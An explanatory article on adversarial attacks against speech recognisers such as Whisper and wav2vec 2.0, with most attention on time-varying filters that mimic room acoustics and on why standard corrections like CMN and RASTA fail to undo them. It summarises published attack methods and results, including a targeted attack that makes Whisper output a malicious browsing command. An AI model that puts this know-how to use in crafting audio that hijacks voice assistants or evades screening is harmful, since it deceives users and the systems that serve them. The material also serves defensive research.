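# Attacks on speech recognition with time-varying filters and room-like responses

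## Speech recognition, filters and adversarial changes to sound

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, live captions, meeting-notes tools and automated phone-call monitoring all use it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone can alter a recording so that the software outputs the wrong words while a human listener notices little. Usually this is done by adding a faint, carefully computed noise to the speech.

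An attacker can also filter the speech instead of adding noise to it. A filter changes the voice itself, as a room does, or as a speaker does by walking around in one. If the attacker designs the filter against a particular recogniser and varies it over time, the recogniser might produce a wrong transcript from speech that a listener would take for ordinary talk in an ordinary room.

### From waveform to words

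A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second for speech, which recognisers first reduce to a shorter form. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend* (Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen, 2026) describes the steps used by Whisper, an open model that OpenAI released in 2022 and the target of many recent attacks. The software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly each frequency is present in a frame. Squaring those strengths discards the phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle. The software next sums the squared values into 80 overlapping bands spaced by the mel scale, mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), which roughly follows human pitch perception and puts the bands closer together at low frequencies. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each sum, because the ear responds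 to loudness roughly logarithmically.

The result is the log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 80 rows, with 100 columns for each second of sound. Whisper always takes in 30 seconds at once, or 3,000 columns, and pads anything shorter with silence. It also sets a floor 80 decibels below the loudest point in the grid and raises every lower value to that floor.

Two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, then turn the grid into text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Its encoder condenses the grid into 50 vectors for each second of audio, and its decoder produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the audio and the tokens before it, so an early mistake can cause errors in later words.

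Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) takes raw audio samples instead of a spectrogram and passes them through seven layers of learned filters. Each output of these layers covers 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new one starts about every 20 milliseconds. A larger network relates the outputs to one another across the whole utterance, and a last layer assigns a probability to every letter at every time step. Training uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line the letters up with the time steps, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins. A beam search then produces words by keeping a shortlist of likely letter strings, while a separate language model raises the scores of those that resemble real text.

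A short filter that shifts only phase barely changes the spectrogram that Whisper takes as input, but it does change the waveform samples that wav2vec 2.0 takes, so a result on one model may not carry over to the other. In a third, newer design, a speech encoder passes its vectors to a general large language model, which produces the transcript.

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the software outputs "turn of the chicken", two of the five words are substituted and one is deleted, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%.

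WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) report a WER of 1.18 under one attack, or 118 errors for every 100 spoken words. Some papers cap WER at 100%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Differences in spelling and punctuation conventions also count as errors unless the text is standardised before scoring. When Radford and colleagues did this, the WER on several datasets fell by as much as half. WER also gives every word equal weight, so "Turn on the kitchen light" would score only 20% in the example above, even though it reverses the command.

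### What a filter does to speech

A filter's impulse response, h, is its output when the input is a single very short click. A filter is linear if its response to two sounds together equals the sum of its responses to each alone. If it also treats every moment of the sound in the same way, it is a linear time-invariant filter, or fixed filter for short. In that case h describes it completely, because a digital recording amounts to a row of clicks of different heights, one per sample. Each click produces its own scaled copy of h, and the output is the sum of the overlapping copies. Engineers call this operation convolution and write it x ∗ h, where x is the original speech. If h is 1 at the first sample, 0.5 three samples later and zero elsewhere, the output is the speech plus an echo at half strength, three samples late.

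The Fourier transform of h is the transfer function H(f), which gives how much the filter strengthens or weakens each frequency and shifts its phase. Convolution in time corresponds to multiplication in frequency, Y(f) = H(f) X(f), so a fixed filter cannot output a frequency that the input lacked. DSPRelated's *Linear Time Invariant Digital Filters* points out that a time-varying filter can. For example, raising and lowering the volume of a 200 Hz tone five times a second adds components at 195 Hz and 205 Hz.

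A room is a fixed filter as long as the talker, the microphone and everything else in it stay still. Its impulse response, called the room impulse response (RIR), is what a microphone records after a single very short click. Convolving dry speech (speech without any room sound) with the RIR gives the speech as that microphone would pick it up. The RIR starts with the direct sound, which travels straight from the mouth to the microphone. Next come the early reflections, which are separate echoes off the walls, floor and ceiling. An echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 10 milliseconds after the direct sound. Later echoes crowd together into a smooth, fading tail called the late reverberation.

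The boundary between early reflections and late reverberation is partly a convention. *Acoustivision Pro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing RIRs, puts the early reflections within the first 50 to 80 milliseconds. *A Hybrid Model for Weakly-Supervised Speech Dereverberation* (2025) instead uses the time at which the echoes start to mix, given by 4V/(cA), where V is the room's volume, A is the area of its walls and c is the speed of sound. For a room of 5 by 4 by 2.5 metres, this is about 7 milliseconds. Under either definition, the tail lasts much longer than one of Whisper's frames, and half a second of reverberation spreads each sound across about fifty columns of the spectrogram.

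The RIR changes when somebody moves. Acousticians often treat each echo as sound from an "image source", a mirror image of the talker behind a wall. *Optimal transport of image sources for interpolation of room impulse responses* (Brunnström, Elvander and Haasler, 2026) uses the fact that every image source moves the same distance as the talker, but in a direction that depends on the walls. A step towards the microphone may therefore shorten the direct path while lengthening the path of an echo off the wall behind the talker. Some echoes also appear or vanish as the talker moves. Because the delays change relative to one another, a correction computed for one position no longer fits the next.

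A filter whose impulse response changes during the sound is a linear time-varying filter, here a changing filter. Shulman (2025), in *Bayesian Modeling and Estimation of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, describes such a filter with a response that has two arguments: h(t, k) is the output at time t caused by a click k samples earlier. With that, the three ways of altering speech fit side by side:

| Change to the speech | Output y at time t | What an attacker chooses |
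|---|---|---|
| Additive perturbation | y(t) = x(t) + d(t) | a separate signal d |
| Fixed filter, x ∗ h | y(t) = Σₖ h(k) x(t − k) | one impulse response h |
| Changing filter | y(t) = Σₖ h(t, k) x(t − k) | an impulse response for every moment t |

If h(t, k) is the same for all t, the bottom row turns into the middle one. An attack that uses either kind of filter makes a convolutional perturbation.

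Any filtered sound can be written as an additive one by setting d = y − x, so the equations do not divide sounds into separate classes. Filtering and additive attacks differ in what the attacker has to work with. A filter's output is made entirely from the speech, so it is silent once the talker has been silent for longer than the filter's response lasts, whereas added noise can continue through the pauses.

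That restriction is weak if the filter can change freely over time. A filter with a single lag only scales the signal, but if its gain can take any value at every sample, setting the gain to y(t)/x(t) produces any desired waveform y(t) wherever the input x(t) is not zero. Smith (2007), in *Introduction to Digital Filters with Audio Applications*, reaches a similar general result, that a time-varying filter can turn a set of pure tones into a set of unconstrained waveforms. The use of a changing filter is therefore almost no evidence of whether the speech will sound natural. That depends on the limits on the filter, especially how long its response lasts and how fast it may change. As a rule of thumb from DSPRelated, a filter changes slowly if it stays roughly constant for as long as its own impulse response lasts.

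### How an attacker searches for the right change

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though to a person it seems unchanged or at least harmless. Attackers usually search for one by adapting gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Training defines a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct one, and repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the sound instead. Calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to each sample in the recording would bring the output closer to what the attacker wants. The attack program adjusts all the samples, runs the recogniser again and repeats, often hundreds of times. The same calculation works for a filter h as well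 as for an added signal d, and filter-based attacks use it to adjust each number in h.

Without a limit, the search would simply drown the speech. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, sets a maximum size for d, and whenever a step overshoots, it shrinks d back to that maximum. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018 puts a price on size as well. In the form given by *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), it looks for the d that minimises

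c · L(f(x + d), target) + ‖d‖²

while no single sample of d may exceed a fixed bound. Here f is the recogniser, L the loss and ‖d‖² the total energy of the added signal. The constant c sets how much a successful attack counts against a quiet one.

Later attacks used a model of hearing, instead of raw energy, to estimate how noticeable their noise would be. They exploit psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency and time. A strong vowel can mask a hiss that would be noticeable in a pause, so the attack program puts its noise under the vowels. A filter adds no separate noise to hide. If anything disguises its effect, it is the resemblance to room acoustics.

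The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is the usual measure of how loud the speech is compared with the added signal. At 35 dB the speech has about 56 times the amplitude of the perturbation; at 40 dB, 100 times. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, used SNR to show that robustness to ordinary noise does little to protect a recogniser from adversarial perturbations. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 1.6% on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks. White noise as loud as the speech raised the WER to 32.6%, and a PGD perturbation at 35 dB raised it to 45.3%. The perturbation did more damage with a small fraction of the amplitude because every sample of it was chosen to increase this particular model's error.

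Those were untargeted attacks, which only have to make the transcript wrong. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen output, which takes more computing. Olivier and Raj needed about 2 minutes of computing per utterance for the untargeted attack on the medium-sized Whisper, and about 25 minutes to make it output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The first token was especially hard to change, so they had to give it extra weight in the loss.

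Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals. Attacks with this access are called white-box, and attacks without it are called black-box. A black-box attacker can query the model repeatedly and learn from its answers, or prepare the sound on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Published white-box results therefore tend to show what is possible against open models such as Whisper, and they overstate what an outsider could do to a commercial service whose workings are secret.

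Attacks also differ in how the sound reaches the model. The attacker can feed the altered file straight in (over the line) or play it through a loudspeaker for a microphone to record (over the air). Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, counts an attack as over-the-air only if it still works after being played and re-recorded. This process easily disrupts most perturbations, because the loudspeaker, the room and background noise all alter a signal that the search had tuned sample by sample. Attacks that work only on files can still do harm. Olivier and Raj give the example of a platform that uses ASR to screen uploads for hateful speech, where the uploader can submit the altered file directly.

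The standard way to make an attack less fragile comes from work on images. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make a physical object that would fool an image classifier from any angle. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises the average result over many random distortions instead of the result for one exact input. Each step applies a new random set of distortions (for them, rotations, lighting changes and camera noise) and follows the averaged gradient. They 3D-printed a turtle using this method, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A wider range of distortions generally requires a larger perturbation.

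For sound, the random distortions are mostly RIRs and background noise. If t is one such distortion, the attacker minimises the average of L(f(t(x + d)), target) over many draws of t. When the attacker adds noise, the perturbation d has to remain effective after the room filters it. A filter attack instead uses room-like changes to the sound as the perturbation, although a real room will still add its own response when a loudspeaker plays the result.

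### Who wants a wrong transcript

Liu and colleagues attacked voice interfaces with a sound of around one second, played from a loudspeaker near the victim just before the victim speaks. They shaped it to resemble a notification tone, a car horn or similar background noise. It can insert a misleading opening phrase into the transcript, replace the transcript with a chosen one, or garble it. Across 13 open models, when the audio was supplied as files, inserting a phrase worked in 97.6% of cases on average and replacing the transcript in 93.4%. Over the air, the figures were 91.5% and 89.5%. The errors then passed into downstream voice assistants and note-taking tools. The attack sound comes before the speech and leaves it unchanged, so it is neither a filter nor an overlay.

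Speakers can also alter their own voices to protect their speech from ASR. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses mass surveillance of calls, where an eavesdropper runs ASR over intercepted speech to extract key information. Its program, AudioShield, alters the user's voice in real time and sends it to the calling software through a virtual microphone, so that the person at the other end understands the speech but the eavesdropper's transcript is wrong. AudioShield changes a compressed internal representation of the speech and rebuilds the sound from it, which avoids the harsh noise of earlier protective perturbations. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases on average in real-time use and in 69% over the air.

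A speaker trying to avoid an eavesdropper's transcription is content with any wrong transcript, but has no access to the eavesdropper's model, cannot wait for a slow optimisation and must remain easy to understand. An attacker on a voice assistant usually wants it to recognise particular words, so a filter that only garbles transcripts would be of limited use. The attacker may not care whether bystanders can understand the sound, as long as nobody finds it suspicious. Disguising the changes as room sound suits the speaker better, since people routinely tolerate echo on calls.

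### An additive attack in 2026

Additive attacks have been refined for years and are the benchmark for filter attacks. In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five sizes of Whisper, white-box and over the line, with 500 utterances from each of two collections of read English. Their attack aims to make the transcript both wrong and extremely long, which ties up the computer that runs the recogniser. The search first uses gradient steps to lower the probability of the correct words. It then lowers the probability of the token that ends the transcript and rewards the model for repeating what it has already produced, using a target text that doubles in length at regular intervals.

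The results at 35 dB on LibriSpeech, next to plain PGD:

| Whisper model | WER, clean | WER, PGD | WER, MORE | Transcript length in tokens, clean → MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 6.66% | 93.17% | 91.01% | 22 → 296 |
| base | 4.90% | 88.73% | 88.42% | 22 → 300 |
| small | 3.64% | 75.23% | 74.28% | 22 → 214 |
| medium | 2.99% | 64.77% | 64.04% | 22 → 234 |
| large | 3.01% | 33.33% | 53.72% | 22 → 301 |

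Larger models are more robust, but even the largest gets more than half of the words wrong. With a somewhat louder perturbation (30 dB), its WER rises to 60.90%. In one case the sentence "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character" came out as "her voice, and her voice", repeated more than a hundred times. The WER figures are, if anything, too low, because Gao and colleagues cut each transcript to the length of the correct text before scoring and capped the rate at 100%, so surplus words like these do not count.

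There is less evidence that nobody would notice the attack. Gao and colleagues ran no listening test; they chose SNRs of 30 and 35 dB because earlier work treats that range as inaudible. That is a reasonable shortcut for faint added noise, but it doesn't work for a filter. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by half a millisecond inverts its waveform. The difference between the original and delayed tones then has twice the amplitude of the tone itself, which gives an SNR of −6 dB, yet the two sound exactly alike. A filter attack can therefore be inaudible at a very low SNR or sound wrong at a high one, so only a listening test can show whether it passes for the effect of a room.

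## Theory: why a fixed correction cannot undo a changing filter

Microphones, telephone lines and rooms filter speech, and engineers removed such filters from recordings long before anyone designed one as an attack. The standard corrections estimate the filter from the recording itself and assume that it is constant or nearly constant.

### A short fixed filter adds a constant

Suppose a microphone weakens every sound near 3,000 Hz by 12 dB. If the speech in that band has levels of 60, 40 and 50 dB in three successive frames, the recording has levels of 48, 28 and 38 dB. The average also drops by 12 dB, from 50 to 38. Subtracting each version's average from its levels gives +10, −10 and 0 dB in both cases, which removes the microphone's effect without the need to measure it.

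This works because a short fixed filter multiplies the spectrum of every frame by the same factor. Avendaño (1997), in *Temporal Processing of Speech in a Time-Feature Space*, derives the result from the convolution. Write X(n, f) for the spectrum of the dry speech in the frame at sample n, and Y(n, f) for that of the filtered speech. With f in cycles per sample,

Y(n, f) = Σₘ h(m) e^(−2πifm) X(n − m, f)

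Each value h(m) of the impulse response thus brings in the spectrum of the speech as it was m samples earlier. If the whole response is much shorter than the frame, moving the frame back by m samples hardly changes its spectrum, and X(n − m, f) is nearly equal to X(n, f). It then comes out of the sum, which leaves the transfer function H(f):

Y(n, f) ≈ H(f) X(n, f)

log|Y(n, f)| ≈ log|X(n, f)| + log|H(f)|

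The last term doesn't depend on the frame index n, so subtracting the average over all frames removes it. Mel bands add a small error because each one sums over frequencies that the filter may scale differently.

Engineers often do the subtraction on the cepstrum, a transform of the log spectrum, and call it cepstral mean normalisation (CMN). The transform is linear, so a term that is constant over time in the log spectrum is also constant in the cepstrum.

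In Avendaño's experience, a frame with tapered ends should be at least four times as long as the impulse response. Whisper's 25-millisecond frames would therefore allow an impulse response of about 6 milliseconds. Telephone lines have short enough responses for the approximation to be reasonable, but rooms do not.

The subtraction also removes whatever is constant in the speech. Avendaño traces the method to Stockham and colleagues, who restored an old recording of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Flattening the recording's average spectrum would have removed part of Caruso's voice along with the colouring of the old equipment. They therefore took a modern recording of the same aria by a similar tenor and divided one average spectrum by the other, which gave an estimate of the equipment's effect alone. *Robust Feature Learning on Long-Duration Sounds for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2021) describes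 a similar loss in software that recognises places by their background sound, where subtracting the average removes the recording device's colouring and some information about the place. The loss usually does little harm to a speech recogniser if its training data went through the same subtraction.

Whisper's preprocessing does not include this subtraction, so Whisper has to rely on its network having learned to ignore a constant colouring. CMN therefore matters here mainly as a correction a defender might add, and as the simplest case of a more general problem.

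### Following a slow drift

If someone turns away from the telephone halfway through a call, the filter changes, and an average over the whole call fits neither half. One remedy is to average over recent frames only. *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification* (2021) describes this form of CMN for software that checks who is talking, and also a version that learns how much of the average to subtract from each feature.

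A sliding average can follow slow changes in the filter, but it also follows slow changes in the speech. Engineers describe both by their modulation frequency, the number of times per second that the level in a band rises and falls. Subtracting a sliding average removes low modulation frequencies and keeps high ones. Hermansky and Pavel (1995), in *Psychophysics of Speech Engineering Systems*, cite speaker-recognition experiments in which a 165-millisecond window worked best. They say this window blocks changes slower than about 1 Hz.

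RASTA, short for relative spectral processing, replaces the sliding average with a filter designed for the purpose. Hermansky, Morgan and colleagues (1991), in *Compensation for the effect of the communication channel*, started from the observation that human hearing responds mostly to changes and is fairly insensitive to steady sounds. A simple version of RASTA takes the log level ℓ(t) of one band in frame t and computes

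r(t) = ℓ(t) − ℓ(t − 1) + C · r(t − 1)

where C is slightly below 1. A constant filter adds the same amount to ℓ(t) and ℓ(t − 1), so it drops out. If the filter suddenly changes and then stays at its new setting, the jump appears in r and shrinks by the factor C with every frame. With C = 0.94 and a new frame every 10 milliseconds, it falls to 37% of its size in 160 milliseconds. That is close to the 170 milliseconds that Hermansky and Pavel report as the best time constant. Their full version also smooths out very fast changes, so that it keeps modulation frequencies between about 1 and 12 Hz.

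That range covers most of what a recogniser needs. *On properties of modulation spectrum for robust automatic speech recognition*, by Kanedera, Hermansky and Arai, found most of the useful linguistic information between 1 and 16 Hz, with the largest contribution at around 4 Hz, roughly the rate of syllables. *Temporal Processing in Audition* cites a survey of nine languages that found a consistent peak around 5 Hz. People depend on much the same range. In listening experiments that Hermansky and Pavel describe, removing changes slower than 2 Hz or faster than 16 Hz hardly reduced intelligibility.

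RASTA also damages some speech. When Hermansky and Pavel applied it to five sustained Czech vowels, it emphasised the transitions and suppressed the steady parts, because a vowel held for half a second is nearly constant, like the effect of a telephone line.

### Why rooms do not fit

An ordinary room's impulse response (RIR) may last half a second, so the sum for Y(n, f) reaches back over two or three syllables. Over that span X(n − m, f) is no longer nearly equal to X(n, f), so we cannot factor it out of the sum. Each frame contains the current sound plus decaying echoes of earlier ones, and taking the logarithm does not separate this mixture into a speech term plus a room term.

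The error therefore depends on what the person has just said. The reverberation time is the time the tail takes to fade by 60 dB. If it is half a second, the tail of a loud vowel fades by 12 dB in a tenth of a second. A consonant 25 dB weaker than the vowel, spoken at that moment, may be 13 dB weaker than the remaining tail. After a pause, the same consonant would come through almost unchanged, so no single constant describes both cases.

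Kingsbury and Morgan, in *Recognizing Reverberant Speech with RASTA-PLP*, tested this on telephone recordings of spoken numbers. They trained recognisers on clean speech, then tested them on recordings convolved with an artificial RIR that imitated a concrete hallway, with reverberation times from 1.4 seconds at high frequencies to 3.1 seconds at low ones. The WER rose from 17.8% to 71.5% with ordinary spectral features and from 16.4% to 74.4% with RASTA. RASTA gave no protection against this reverberation, and its WER on the reverberant speech was higher than that of ordinary features by a small but statistically significant margin. The recognisers are old, but they failed because of the short frames, and the same problem affects any method that treats a long response as a constant in each band.

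Longer frames help if the room stays the same. For a room with a reverberation time of 0.56 seconds, Avendaño used frames of 2 seconds, subtracted the average over 10 seconds and then converted the result back to short frames for the recogniser. On connected spoken numbers, the WER fell from 34.8% to 22.8% for reverberant speech but rose from 8.6% to 13.5% for clean speech. The RIR in this experiment was fixed, and Avendaño notes that a slowly varying room may need a different strategy. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers 2 metres within one of these frames. No frame length works well for a filter that is both long and changing, because covering the response takes long frames and tracking its changes takes short ones.

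### A gain that rises and falls three times a second

Even a very short filter can get past the subtraction if it changes. Suppose it stays nearly constant within each frame but differs from one frame to the next. Its transfer function then needs a time index:

log|Y(n, f)| ≈ log|X(n, f)| + log|H(n, f)|

Subtracting the average over the recording removes the average of log|H(n, f)| and leaves all the movement around it.

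If the gain of one band is 6 sin(2π · 3t) dB, it rises to 6 dB above normal and falls to 6 dB below it three times a second, roughly doubling and halving the amplitude. The average gain is zero over whole cycles and at most about 0.06 dB over a recording of about ten seconds, so CMN removes almost none of this variation. RASTA also lets it through, because 3 Hz is well inside the range it is designed to keep.

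A defender could shorten the averaging window until it follows the swing. For a window of T seconds centred on the current frame, a change at f Hz keeps a fraction |1 − sin(πfT)/(πfT)| of its size:

| Averaging window | Drift at 0.1 Hz | Attacker's swing at 3 Hz | Speech rhythm at 4 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 s | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 s | under 1% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.1 s | under 1% | 14% | 24% |

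A one-second window defends well against slow drift. But a window short enough to remove most of the 3 Hz swing also removes most of the syllable rhythm, and with it much of what distinguishes words.

A very narrow filter at 3 Hz would do better against this swing, because it would remove only a little of the speech's own modulation. But the attacker can instead use an irregular gain, which spreads its changes over the whole range from 1 to 16 Hz and can follow a different pattern in each band.

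A "slow" filter in this kind of attack must therefore change over a period longer than a frame but shorter than the averaging window. A 3 Hz cycle lasts 333 milliseconds, more than thirteen times the length of a Whisper frame, and the gain changes by less than 3 dB within any one frame. Each frame is still ordinary speech with slightly altered levels. But the cycle is short compared with an averaging window of a second or more. Speech itself also changes at most of the rates between these two limits.

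The calculation gives the variation that remains after a fixed correction, but that variation may be harmless. A network trained on varied recordings could well transcribe speech correctly despite a regular 6 dB swing in one band. An attacker still has to search for a pattern of gains that makes the recogniser output different words.

### One reflection and a moving talker

Movement in a room produces changes at these rates without any attacker. The simplest case has the direct sound and one reflection at 0.8 times its strength:

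y(t) = x(t) + 0.8 x(t − τ)

|H(f)| = |1 + 0.8 e^(−2πifτ)|

The delay τ is the difference between the two path lengths divided by the speed of sound, 343 metres per second. At frequencies where the reflection arrives in step with the direct sound, the two add up to 1.8, or +5 dB. At frequencies where it arrives half a cycle late, they nearly cancel and leave 0.2, or −14 dB. The dip lowest in frequency is at 1/(2τ). If the reflected path is 34.3 cm longer than the direct one, τ is 1 millisecond and this dip is at 500 Hz. If the difference is 28.6 cm, the dip moves to 600 Hz.

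This filter has an exact inverse for any given position. The correction takes the recorded sample and subtracts 0.8 times its own output from τ earlier, which cancels the echo completely. At 500 Hz it amplifies the sound by 14 dB to fill the dip. If the talker then moves and the correction stays as it was, it amplifies the wrong frequency:

| | Level at 500 Hz | Level at 600 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| First position (34.3 cm), uncorrected | −14.0 dB | −4.6 dB |
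| First position, with its exact inverse | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Second position (28.6 cm), uncorrected | −6.0 dB | −14.0 dB |
| Second position, with the first position's inverse | +8.0 dB | −9.4 dB |

The old inverse still helps a little at 600 Hz, but at 500 Hz it turns a moderate dip into a larger peak. Overall, it makes the second position's response less flat, increasing the root-mean-square deviation between 0 and 6,000 Hz from 5.5 dB without correction to 7.7 dB.

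The two path differences are 5.7 cm apart. Because the two paths can change in opposite directions, about 3 cm of movement may be enough to get from one difference to the other. At 1 metre per second that takes 30 milliseconds, hardly longer than one frame. Hopgood, Evers and Fortune note in *Bayesian Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech from a Moving Talker* that a talker moving at this speed in a real room covers 50 millimetres in 50 milliseconds, which might be enough to invalidate the assumption of a fixed filter.

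While the talker keeps moving in that direction, the dips sweep through the spectrum. The path difference changes by up to 2 metres per second, which is 2.9 wavelengths at 500 Hz. A narrow band at that frequency therefore gets louder and quieter about three times a second, and one at 1,000 Hz nearly six times. This resembles the artificial gain in the previous example but covers a wider range. In a real room many reflections overlap and the pattern is less regular. But ordinary movement could still produce the same changes as an attack filter that varies at these rates, so a defence that rejected every recording with such changes would reject people who walk while they talk.

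Movement also shifts the pitch, through the Doppler effect. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Physical Awareness to LLMs through Sounds*, model it as a delay that changes steadily with time. For a talker who starts d₀ metres away and moves off at v metres per second, with c as the speed of sound,

y(t) = x(t − (d₀ + vt)/c)

When a sound path lengthens at speed v, the sound is stretched by a factor of about 1 + v/c, where c is the speed of sound. At 1 metre per second the shift is 1/343, or 0.3%, so a 1,000 Hz tone drops by 3 Hz. A semitone is a change of about 6%, twenty times as much. A 25-millisecond frame cannot separate frequencies closer than about 40 Hz, so the shift is barely visible in a spectrogram. At walking speed, the changing interference between paths affects a recogniser far more than the Doppler shift of any single path.

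Real RIRs are harder to invert than one with a single weak echo. At 10,000 samples per second, a reverberation time of half a second corresponds to about 5,000 coefficients, and the inverse has to account for all of them. Hopgood and colleagues point out that a small change in the RIR can greatly change its inverse, because the inverse amplifies most where the room response is weakest. Many RIRs also have no stable inverse that works in real time. In the single-echo example, if the reflection were 1.25 times as strong as the direct sound, the correction would multiply its own earlier output by 1.25 at every step, so any small error would grow without limit.

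Ignoring phase avoids part of this problem. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025) works with spectrogram magnitudes because inverse filtering of the waveform is not robust when the speaker moves, but it still assumes that the RIR stays fixed. *Dereverberation Filter by Deconvolution with Frequency Bin Specific Faded Impulse Response* (Ciba, 2026) makes inverse filtering more tolerant by fading the estimated impulse response at a different rate for each frequency. The method is for a known recording setup, and Ciba notes that some uses would need real-time adaptation if the response changes during the recording.

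### Guessing the filter from one microphone

To keep up with a changing filter, a correction would have to estimate the filter repeatedly, usually from the filtered recording alone. Engineers call this blind estimation. With one microphone it is difficult because the recording gives only the sum in log|Y| = log|X| + log|H|, where Y is the recording, X the speech and H the filter. If the estimate of the speech in some band is 5 dB too high and the estimate of the filter is 5 dB too low, the sum still matches the recording exactly.

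Hopgood and colleagues show that the same recording can be split into source and filter in several ways. If a fixed filter h is the convolution of two shorter filters, h₁ and h₂, the recording could be the dry speech x heard through both, or a differently coloured voice, x ∗ h₂, heard through h₁ alone. They list eight such splits, including the implausible one in which the talker made a single click and the room produced everything else. More accurate measurement doesn't help a defender choose between them, so the defender has to know something about speech or about rooms.

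The most useful fact for separating speech from a room's filter is that the room stays still while the talker's mouth moves. The statistical properties of speech stay roughly the same for only 20 to 50 milliseconds. One method that Hopgood and colleagues describe cuts the recording into short blocks and finds the resonances in each. Suppose one block has resonances at 500, 900 and 1,500 Hz, and a later one has them at 300, 900 and 2,300 Hz. The resonance at 900 Hz probably belongs to the room, because it appears in both. Two blocks might share a resonance by chance, but this is very unlikely across two hundred blocks. The estimate therefore improves as the recording gets longer, since the speech keeps changing and the filter stays the same.

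CMN is a crude form of this reasoning. It treats everything that stays constant as the filter and everything that changes as speech.

If the filter changes from block to block, recording for longer does not help in this way. The resonance at 900 Hz may be at 940 Hz in the next block and at 850 Hz in the one after, while the resonances of the voice move similarly. Each block adds new speech and a new filter, so nothing repeats that would identify either. According to Hopgood and colleagues, the source and the filter can be separated if they vary at different rates. An attacker who varies the filter at the same rate as the speech removes that difference.

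There is a middle ground, and much of the dispute about how well such attacks could resist correction falls into it. A defender may assume that the filter changes smoothly. Hopgood and colleagues write each filter coefficient as a weighted sum of a few known curves, such as slow waves or polynomials, and estimate only the weights:

aₚ(n) = Σₖ aₚ,ₖ gₖ(n − p)

Here aₚ(n) is the p-th coefficient at sample n, the gₖ are the known curves and the aₚ,ₖ are the unknown weights. If five curves are enough for a whole sentence, each coefficient has five unknown weights, regardless of the sentence's length. But smooth curves cannot follow a sudden jump, and adding more curves to capture rapid changes eventually produces as many unknowns as the changing response itself has.

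The attacker thus faces a trade-off. A filter that changes abruptly is harder to estimate than one that changes smoothly, as a real talker's would, but it probably sounds less like a room.

Measurements suggest that a room's resonances change fairly smoothly with natural movement. Hopgood and colleagues measured 910 RIRs in a small office by shifting a row of 26 microphones in small steps over 70 millimetres. They modelled the range from 600 to 1,200 Hz with 16 coefficients and tracked the resonances from step to step. The resonances moved along reasonably smooth paths, although they moved further than in a simulation of the same room. Hopgood and colleagues consider it an open question whether the speech and the room's effect can be separated at all using only a real recording.

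### What can still recover the speech

A filter that a simple correction cannot undo may still be removable. The clearest evidence comes from Kingsbury and Morgan's three listeners, who got only 6.1% of the words wrong when transcribing the hallway recordings that gave the recognisers error rates above 65%. The listeners had a list of the possible words and could replay each recording, but they had no second microphone and no measurement of the hallway, so the information about the words was still in the recordings. Training on reverberant speech also helped the recogniser with ordinary features, whose WER fell from 71.5% to 50.3% without any step that removed the reverberation. The filter in these tests was fixed and nobody had designed it to mislead, so the results are weak evidence of how well people or machines would cope with an attack.

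A second microphone gives the defender much more to work with. The two recordings are y₁ = h₁ ∗ x and y₂ = h₂ ∗ x, with the same speech and different filters. Filtering each recording with the other microphone's response gives the same result,

h₂ ∗ y₁ = h₁ ∗ y₂

since both sides equal h₁ ∗ h₂ ∗ x. This equation contains only the recordings and the two filters, so a program can estimate the filters without knowing anything about the speech. The method fails for any factor that the two responses have in common. *Blind MultiChannel Identification and Equalization for Dereverberation and Noise Reduction* (2017), which applies the idea to short frames, treats such "common zeros" as one of its main difficulties. Tonelli, Jafari and Davies, in *A Multi-Channel Maximum Likelihood Approach to De-Reverberation*, compare methods with one and several microphones and build an adaptive method on the advantages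 of having several.

How much this helps depends on where the attacker puts the filter. If the attacker alters a file and plays it through a loudspeaker, every microphone in the room records speech that has passed through the same filter. The equation above can then at best remove the room's effect and recover the attacker's version of the speech. If a physical filter sits close to one microphone, a second microphone elsewhere would pick up the voice without it. That could apply to a moving metamaterial device, a structure whose fine shape filters the sound passing through it.

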